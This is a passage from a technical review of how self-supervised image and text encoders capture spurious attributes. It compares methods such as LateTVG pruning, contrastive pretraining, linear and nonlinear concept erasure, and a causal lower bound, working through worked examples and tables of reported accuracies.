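Each formula adds the links between views that agree on the property and subtracts those between views that don't. With weights of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, in the order above, the results are about 0.89 for the attribute and 0.75 for the label. If Z can encode only one of the two, it encodes the attribute. The paper swaps two symbols between the definition and the proof, but this is the reading that fits its argument.

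The researchers conclude that a linear head will tend to separate the data by the spurious attribute. This is plausible for a head fitted on correlated data, where the attribute also predicts the label. If the head is fitted on decorrelated data, the attribute doesn't predict the label, so a competent head would use the label component, even though it is smaller. The theory can explain a low score for that head only if Z lacks the capacity to encode the label or noise hides the label component.

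The researchers measured connectivity by training classifiers to tell two groups apart and testing them on altered images. They used the error rate to estimate how often the alterations make one group look like the other.

| Dataset | Same attribute, different label | Same label, different attribute |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% |
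| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% |

The links through the attribute are stronger on all four datasets, as the theory requires. But these figures also include mistakes that the classifiers would make on unaltered images. Telling a land bird from a water bird is harder than telling land from water, with or without cropping, so the table probably overstates the effect of the alterations.

Equalising the group sizes doesn't remove the links, because the alterations still act on each image in the same way. Repeating rare images during SimSiam training until the groups were equal raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on Spurious CIFAR-10, a set of object photographs in which the colour of added lines correlates with the class.

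### Pruning the late layers

*Views Can Be Deceiving* proposes a remedy called LateTVG, which alters the encoder as well as the image. One view of the image goes through the ordinary encoder. The other goes through a copy in which the smallest weights in the last few layers are set to zero, and training pulls the two outputs together. The method periodically makes a new copy from the current encoder. The researchers tried zeroing between 50% and 95% of the weights in those layers.

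The researchers hypothesize that the late layers hold features that pruning easily disrupts, and that pruning most harms a network's handling of rare examples. Those examples would then produce a larger loss and get more attention. The researchers don't test each step of this explanation.

The next table shows worst-group accuracies, with all heads trained on balanced data. The encoders trained without labels used SimSiam and started from random weights.

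| Dataset | SimSiam | LateTVG, best setting | LateTVG, mean of five best | Encoder trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 81.7% |
| Coloured MNIST | 80.7% | 83.1% | 77.2% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 54.6% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 56.3% | 51.9% | 41.1% |

The largest gain, 37 points on MetaShift, is doubtful. The paper reports an average accuracy of 70.1% for the same method there, which is impossibly lower than its reported accuracy on the worst group. The results for coloured MNIST and Waterbirds have the same inconsistency, perhaps because the two figures come from different runs. The means of the five best settings are more reliable. They show gains of 18 points on MetaShift, 11 on Spurious CIFAR-10 and about 4 on CelebA and Waterbirds, but a loss of 3.5 points on coloured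 MNIST. With SimCLR in place of SimSiam, the best settings gained 2 to 14 points.

Another experiment used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes that networks often recognise by their surroundings. With the object greyed out, ordinary SimSiam had an accuracy of 61.6%, and the least accurate pruned version had 50.7%. The researchers read this as less reliance on the surroundings. However, accuracy on the intact pictures fell by about the same amount, from 79.5% to 68.4%, so pruning seems to have made this encoder worse in general.

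The encoder trained with labels is far ahead on three datasets. Shi and colleagues found a large advantage for self-supervised encoders, but mainly when the spurious attribute predicted the label perfectly. It does not in these datasets, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

SimSiam failed almost completely on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 50.7%, about what a head fitted on balanced data would get by guessing between two classes. The encoder had recorded the background but very little about the bird that a linear classifier could use. A classifier using the encoder's output had an error rate of 9.4% when separating groups with the same kind of bird but different backgrounds, and 44.9% when separating groups with the same background but different birds. LateTVG hardly changed the error for birds (44.6%) and raised the error for backgrounds to 13.5%.

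Refitting the last layer on balanced data works well after training with labels, but the researchers conclude that it is not enough for self-supervised encoders. Their results support this for small datasets and encoders that start from random weights. With fewer than 5,000 pictures, even the encoder trained with labels did badly on Waterbirds.

### Unlabelled images from the shifted data

*Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) is more favourable to contrastive training. In its model, the spurious inputs equal the label in the original data and are random in the shifted data. The alterations multiply every input by its own random number between 0 and 1, so they favour neither kind of feature. In this model, contrastive training makes the core feature larger relative to the spurious one. Some correlation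 with the spurious feature remains, so a head fitted on the original data still does worse than it could.

The encoder in this model also trains on unlabelled images from the shifted data, where the correlation is already broken. Using such images helps in practice. Across eight real shifts, networks with contrastive pretraining on images from both the original and the shifted data averaged 62.4% accuracy on shifted data, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training with labels. Both used labels only from the original data.

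The researchers then added self-training, in which a classifier predicts labels for the shifted images and then trains on those labels. This raised accuracy to 67.6%. With an encoder pretrained only on original images, self-training reached only about 62%.

The unlabelled training set in Wang and Jordan's test should contain only correlated images. If it also contains decorrelated images, a high score may depend on them, even though the encoder never saw a label.

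### What reconstruction rewards

An autoencoder has no partner to find. It has to predict pixels, so the reward for recording a feature depends on how many pixels the feature changes and by how much. Suppose a feature has two values, with shares p and 1 − p, and switching between them changes pixel j by δⱼ. If Z doesn't record the feature, the decoder can do no better than predict the average of the two, and the expected squared error from this is

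p(1 − p) Σⱼ δⱼ²

Suppose the ink in a coloured digit covers 100 pixels, each with a red and a green value between 0 and 1, and that a 3 and an 8 differ in only 20 pixels. Without the colour, the decoder has to guess 0.5 for both values in every inked pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 × 200 = 50. If it knows the colour but not the digit, the squared error is 0.25 × 20 = 5, so knowing the colour reduces the error ten times as much as knowing the digit.

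Correlation between colour and digit reduces the digit's share further. If they match in 90% of images, the digit can usually be predicted from the colour, so an encoder that records the colour but not the digit increases the loss by only 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8.

This preference is exact in a linear autoencoder with a k-dimensional code. Its best solution keeps the k directions in which the pixels vary most, which are the directions that principal component analysis (PCA) finds. Freeze then Train applies PCA to the output of an ImageNet encoder, where a bird may account for much more of the variation than it does among the pixels.

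Deep autoencoders are more flexible and can often encode both features, as those of Shi and colleagues did with joined digits and photographs. But ignoring small differences in outline still adds little to the reconstruction error, which may be why their autoencoders did poorly on the ovals, hearts and squares even when colour was only weakly correlated with shape. The loss of a variational autoencoder also penalises information in Z, which further encourages it to drop such details.

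### Large pretrained encoders

Most users start from an encoder that someone else trained on a large, general dataset. *Views Can Be Deceiving* tested several of these encoders without training them further, again measuring worst-group accuracy with a linear head. The last row repeats the results for the SimSiam encoders trained from scratch on each dataset.

| Encoder | CelebA | Coloured MNIST | MetaShift | Waterbirds |
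|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.2% | 88.9% | 83.1% | 81.1% |
| SimCLR, trained on ImageNet | 87.2% | 85.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% |
| SimSiam, trained on ImageNet | 84.4% | 86.4% | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| With labels, trained on ImageNet | 79.4% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| SimSiam, trained on the dataset itself | 77.5% | 80.7% | 42.3% | 48.3% |

SimSiam gains 31 points on Waterbirds when it trains on ImageNet instead, so the objective alone doesn't explain its earlier failure. ImageNet has far more pictures and shows birds in many more surroundings. On coloured MNIST, encoders trained on photographs even beat the SimSiam encoder trained on the digits. Part of that difference may come from network size, because the pretrained encoders were larger.

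No type of pretraining is best on every task. The three encoders trained without class labels beat the one trained with them by 5 to 8 points on hair colour, which is not an ImageNet class. The encoder trained with labels is best on birds, which are well represented among the ImageNet classes. Izmailov and colleagues compared initial weights for the same kind of network, including weights from the self-supervised methods DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, and trained each network with labels on the target dataset. After they refitted the heads, labelled pretraining did slightly better than the self-supervised methods.

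These encoders date from 2022 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher. Their scores are consistent with CLIP using a logo to recognise garbage trucks, because a classifier head fitted on balanced data can ignore an attribute that the encoder still represents.

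## Testing for spurious information that remains

A classifier fitted on decorrelated data can score just as well with an encoder that captures both digit and colour as with one that captures only the digit. This is fine for users who only need the digit. Others may also need the spurious attribute A to be absent from Z, perhaps because A is sensitive, such as sex, or because the next classifier will be trained on correlated data. They can try to predict A from Z, check how far a classifier trained on correlated data relies on A, or estimate the causal effect of the captured features on the label.

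### Predicting the spurious attribute

The most direct test uses the same protocol but changes the target to A. The researcher freezes the encoder, trains a classifier on decorrelated data to predict A from Z, and measures its accuracy on held-out images. For the coloured digits, guessing gives 50% accuracy. No colours were flipped, so the classifier can reach 100% if the encoder records colour perfectly.

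Correlated data would give false positives, because the digit is itself a clue to the colour. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) measured this effect in text in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They simplified MultiNLI to the question of whether one sentence contradicts another, and treated negation words such as "never" as the unwanted attribute. They trained an encoder only on examples without negation, so representing negation would not have helped it in training, and then fitted classifiers to detect negation. Accuracy was about 50% when label and negation were unrelated, and it rose as the correlation grew, because the classifiers used features of the main task.

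Label errors can cause the same problem in data that look balanced. In the earlier example with 10,000 correlated images, a quarter of the labels are wrong. Suppose a researcher draws equal numbers of images for each combination of colour and label. Of the red images labelled "3", 96% show a 3 (3,375 of 3,500). Of the red images labelled "8", 75% are 3s with the wrong label (1,125 of 1,500). In the balanced sample, 86% of red images therefore show a 3, and a representation that records only the digit predicts colour with 86% accuracy. Wang and Jordan avoid this by removing the correlation between colour and the digit itself.

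*Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* examines three frozen encoders on Waterbirds, two trained with labels (ResNet-50 and RegNetY) and one trained without them (DINOv2). A linear layer could predict both the bird type and the background well from Z. The researchers then tried two ways of separating the bird information from the background information.

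In the first, they measured how strongly each coordinate of Z responds to bird pixels and to background pixels, and kept only those that responded most strongly to the bird relative to the background. In the second, they trained a linear autoencoder that splits Z into a part for predicting the bird, a part for predicting the background, and a remainder that helps rebuild Z. The loss penalises statistical dependence between the bird part and the background part. Because bird and background are related in the original training images, the researchers repeated images from the rarer groups until all four groups were the same size.

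The table gives worst-group accuracy at classifying the bird. All heads except those in the last row learned from the usual correlated images.

| Input to the linear head | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Z | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Only coordinates that favour the bird | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| Bird part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 principal components of the bird part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
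| All of Z, head trained on balanced images | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

Dropping coordinates helped with ResNet-50 and RegNetY but not with DINOv2, whose individual coordinates probably mix bird and background. Even ResNet-50 stayed 15 points below a head trained on balanced images. The bird part of the autoencoder came closer for two encoders, and reducing it to 20 principal components left gaps of 0.6 to 3.7 points. Some of these gaps may be noise, since the balanced figures have a spread of one to four points. The paper doesn't report how well a classifier can still predict the background from the bird part, which would be needed to claim that no background information remains there.

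### When a classifier can't find the attribute

If a classifier predicts A well on held-out decorrelated images, Z contains information about A. Failure to predict A is much weaker evidence that Z lacks this information. In the earlier example with the product of colour and digit, a linear head couldn't predict the digit although Z determined it exactly. Similarly, Z can contain the colour in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

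Many methods for removing an attribute from a finished representation have this gap, because they aim only at linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict A. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the equivalent condition for a matrix P that transforms Z:

P Cov(Z, A) = 0

An earlier method, LEACE, chooses the P that meets this condition while changing Z as little as possible. Holsteg and colleagues propose SPLICE, which adds the requirement P Cov(Z, Y) = Cov(Z, Y) to preserve the linear relationship with the label. They also prove that this requirement makes no difference when a linear head is refitted without a penalty on its weights, because all projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. SPLICE can help when the head has such a penalty or is not refitted.

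The result also depends on which data are used to estimate the covariance. Suppose Z consists of the digit D and the colour A, each written as +1 or −1, and the two match in 90% of images. The covariance of Z with A is then (0.8, 1), so P removes a direction that is partly the digit and leaves a multiple of D − 0.8A. This remainder is uncorrelated with colour in the correlated data, but in decorrelated data D − 0.8A has a covariance of −0.8 with colour. It also takes a different value for each of the four combinations of digit and colour (0.2, 1.8, −1.8 and −0.2), so a flexible classifier can recover the colour perfectly from either kind of data. If the covariance is estimated from decorrelated data instead, it is (0, 1), and P removes only the colour.

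Kumar and colleagues prove a related weakness in methods that find the unwanted direction by training a classifier. Suppose colour alone separates red from green images perfectly. A max-margin classifier for colour will still use the digit if the digit agrees with the colour in the images nearest the boundary, because doing so moves those images further from the boundary. Null-space projection repeatedly trains a classifier for A and deletes the direction it uses, so it can also delete part of the digit.

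They tested null-space projection on classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so removing it should have changed nothing. On MultiNLI, repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy on the label to random guessing whenever the label and the attribute were correlated. On artificial sentences, stopping early could leave the classifier more reliant on the attribute. When the label and the attribute matched in 80% of the sentences, accuracy began to fall after several rounds of projection. By then, changing the attribute in a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before any removal.

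Adversarial removal trains the encoder so that a second classifier has difficulty predicting the attribute A. When Kumar and colleagues tried it on correlated data, the second classifier's accuracy levelled off above 50%, at a value that depended on how often the label and attribute matched. We would expect this if the encoder had dropped the attribute, because the label would still help predict it. But an encoder that kept the attribute could produce the same accuracy, so we can't tell from the accuracy whether removal worked.

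Newer methods try to protect against nonlinear classifiers too. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes this problem as largely open. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes such as gender after earlier nonlinear methods had tried to remove them. Their own method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which the Waterbirds autoencoder also used as its penalty. Its estimate from n examples is

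HSIC = trace(KHLH) / n²

K holds the similarity between every pair of representations, L holds the same for attribute values, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when images with similar representations tend to share the attribute. With suitable similarity functions, the true value is zero only if Z and A are independent, so the criterion also covers nonlinear relationships.

Obliviator also rewards dependence on the task label. It works in small steps, which lets researchers track how much task accuracy they lose as the attribute becomes harder to recover. Akbari and colleagues report a better trade-off with representations from more capable language models.

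Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, give a formal guarantee for an autoencoder that treats the attribute A as a separate input. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of A, under their assumptions no classifier can recover A from the cleaned representation. But the guarantee requires independence in the whole population, and we can't confirm that from a finite sample.

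A researcher who reports that a classifier couldn't predict A should say what kind of classifier they used and how small an effect the test could have detected. With 5,000 held-out images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a classifier that scores 50% could have a true accuracy of 51% because a faint trace of colour remains. If several flexible classifiers still fail when given more training images, hidden information is less likely but still possible.

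### A classifier carried over from correlated data

Many users have only correlated data for training their classifier, so the natural test is to fit a head on correlated images and measure its accuracy on decorrelated ones. The difference between this accuracy and that of a refitted head is the linear head bias described earlier, which measures how much A influences one particular classifier.

Average accuracy can hide that influence, as it can with the two halves of the Waterbirds test set. With a quarter of the labels flipped, a head that identifies 70% of the digits correctly, whatever their colour, scores 60%. A head that relies partly on colour might identify every digit that has its usual colour but only 40% of the others. On a decorrelated test set, it would score 75% on the half with the usual colours and 45% on the other half, so it would also score 60% overall.

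Kumar and colleagues base a spuriousness score on the mismatched half:

ψ = | 1 − acc / acc* |

Here acc is the classifier's accuracy on mismatched examples, and acc* is the accuracy on the same examples of a classifier that doesn't use A. They train this second classifier on examples that all have the same value of A. If the second classifier scores 75%, the head that relies partly on colour has a ψ of 0.4 (1 − 45/75). The other head has a ψ of 0 if 60% is the best accuracy its representation allows.

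Testing with a carried-over classifier can give a different result from testing on decorrelated data, as the Waterbirds table shows. DINOv2 is half a point better than RegNetY when the heads are trained on balanced images, and five points better when they are trained on correlated images. A user with balanced images could choose either encoder, but DINOv2 is the better choice for a user with only the ordinary training set.

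The test result also depends on how the head is fitted. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* uses the optimiser L-BFGS with no penalty on the weights, and warns that stochastic gradient descent can produce very different heads, some with better worst-group accuracy, especially if training stops early. The whitening experiments described earlier also changed the accuracy of carried-over heads without changing what the encoder had captured.

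A small drop in accuracy also does not always mean that a representation is good. Wang and Jordan trained classifiers on Kindle reviews and tested them on ordinary reviews and on a counterfactual set that differed from the training data. The accuracy of logistic regression on the words fell from 85.0% on the ordinary reviews to 46.8% on the counterfactual set. The accuracy of a classifier using a representation from CAUSAL-REP fell only from 61.8% to 57.2%. This classifier did better on the counterfactual set, but an accuracy of 57.2% suggests that the representation captured sentiment only weakly.

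Good performance by a carried-over head on decorrelated data also can't show that colour is absent from the representation. The head may have learned to use the digit because that was easier, and a different head could still rely on the colour.

### The causal lower bound

Wang and Jordan also propose a measure that needs no decorrelated images. It is a lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), which surplus colour information can lower. CAUSAL-REP maximises the same bound, but here it is calculated for a finished encoder.

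Let b be the share of images that would have the label y only with Z = z, c the share that would have it only with Z ≠ z, and a the share that would have it either way. Setting Z to z in every image would give a share a + b the label y. Setting Z to other values would give a share a + c that label. The difference, b − c, is a lower bound on the PNS, because the PNS is b and c can't be negative.

To estimate this difference from ordinary data, a researcher has to account for whatever makes core and spurious features occur together. The procedure has three steps:

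1. Fit a factor model to infer the hidden variables C for each image, as CAUSAL-REP does.
2. Fit a model that predicts the label Y from Z and C together.
3. Use that model to compute

Σ_c P(C = c) [ P(Y = y | Z = z, C = c) − P(Y = y | Z ≠ z, C = c) ]

For example, the digits might come from two equally large notebooks with different paper. In the first, 95% of the digits are 3s and 95% are in red ink. In the second, 95% are 8s and 95% are in green ink. Digit and colour are independent within each notebook, but 90.5% of the combined images are red 3s or green 8s (0.95² + 0.05²). A quarter of the labels are flipped.

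If Z records only colour and the researcher ignores the notebooks, the label "8" has a probability of about 70% for green digits and 30% for red ones, a difference of 0.4. Within each notebook, green and red digits are equally likely to be 8s, so the calculation with C gives 0. If Z records the digit, the label "8" has a probability of 75% for 8s and 25% for 3s in both notebooks, so the bound is 0.5.

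Without the right adjustment, a spurious feature can look like a cause. Wang and Jordan simulated a cause of the label and a second feature that often had the same value but didn't affect the label. They correctly identified the second feature as spurious from its bound when they held the cause fixed, but without that adjustment the bound rose as the two features became more correlated. If the features differ in 10% of cases, the unadjusted difference is about 0.47 for the spurious feature and 0.6 for the cause. If an encoder records only colour, its representation has no digit coordinate to hold fixed, so the adjustment depends entirely on C.

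The calculation is valid under three conditions. One of them, pinpointability, requires each image to determine C almost exactly, just as the paper determines it for the notebooks. In a small example, Wang and Jordan check that the remaining variance of C is below 0.01, a threshold they call subjective. A factor model can pass this check and still infer the wrong hidden variables.

Positivity means the captured features can still take all their values once C is known. Each notebook has to contain some 3s and some 8s, in both colours. A very detailed factor model can violate this condition by including the digit itself in C.

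Observability means that the pixels Z depends on can take every combination of values. Whole images don't satisfy this, because some pixels are predictable from the others. Wang and Jordan therefore limit their guarantee to representations that effectively depend on a suitable subset of the pixels. CAUSAL-REP has a penalty that encourages such representations, but an ordinary encoder usually uses the whole image, so for most encoders the bound is at best a rough guide.

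The bound also requires labels for the correlated images, and these labels are usually missing when training is unsupervised. CAUSAL-REP can train on image tags instead, but a bound for those tags measures how well Z distinguishes individual images, not whether Z captures the digit.

In practice, Wang and Jordan use an approximation based on a linear model. If a coordinate of Z has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to C, its score grows with the square of its weight in predicting the label from C and all the coordinates. The score is useful for comparing coordinates within a dataset, but it is not a probability.

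When core and spurious features are perfectly correlated, positivity fails. The factor model assumes that different pixels are independent once C is known. If colour always matches the digit, the two can be independent given C only if C determines both. In the notebook example, the first notebook would then contain only red 3s and the second only green 8s. To compute the bound for the digit, a researcher would need the probability of the label "8" for an 8 in the first notebook, which contains no 8s. The same problem arises for green ink, so the data determine neither bound. A fitted model could still produce a number by extrapolating, so it is important to check positivity first. Wang and Jordan report that in their CelebA experiment, pairing either goatee or moustache with sex violates positivity.

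### Four encoders compared

The table shows these measurements for four invented encoders for the digits in the notebooks. It assumes plenty of data, capable classifiers and a factor model that correctly identifies the notebook. The column for Wang and Jordan's test uses a head trained on decorrelated data. All accuracies are measured on decorrelated test images.

| What the encoder records | Label, Wang and Jordan's test | Colour predicted from Z | Label, head trained on correlated data | Causal lower bound |
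|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 75% | 50% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 50% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Digit and colour | 75% | 100% | 50% to 75%, depending on the head | 0.5 for the digit coordinate, 0 for the colour coordinate |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Predicting the label and the colour on decorrelated data is enough to tell all four encoders apart. The carried-over head can't do this alone, because it can score 75% whether or not Z contains colour, and 50% even when Z contains the digit.
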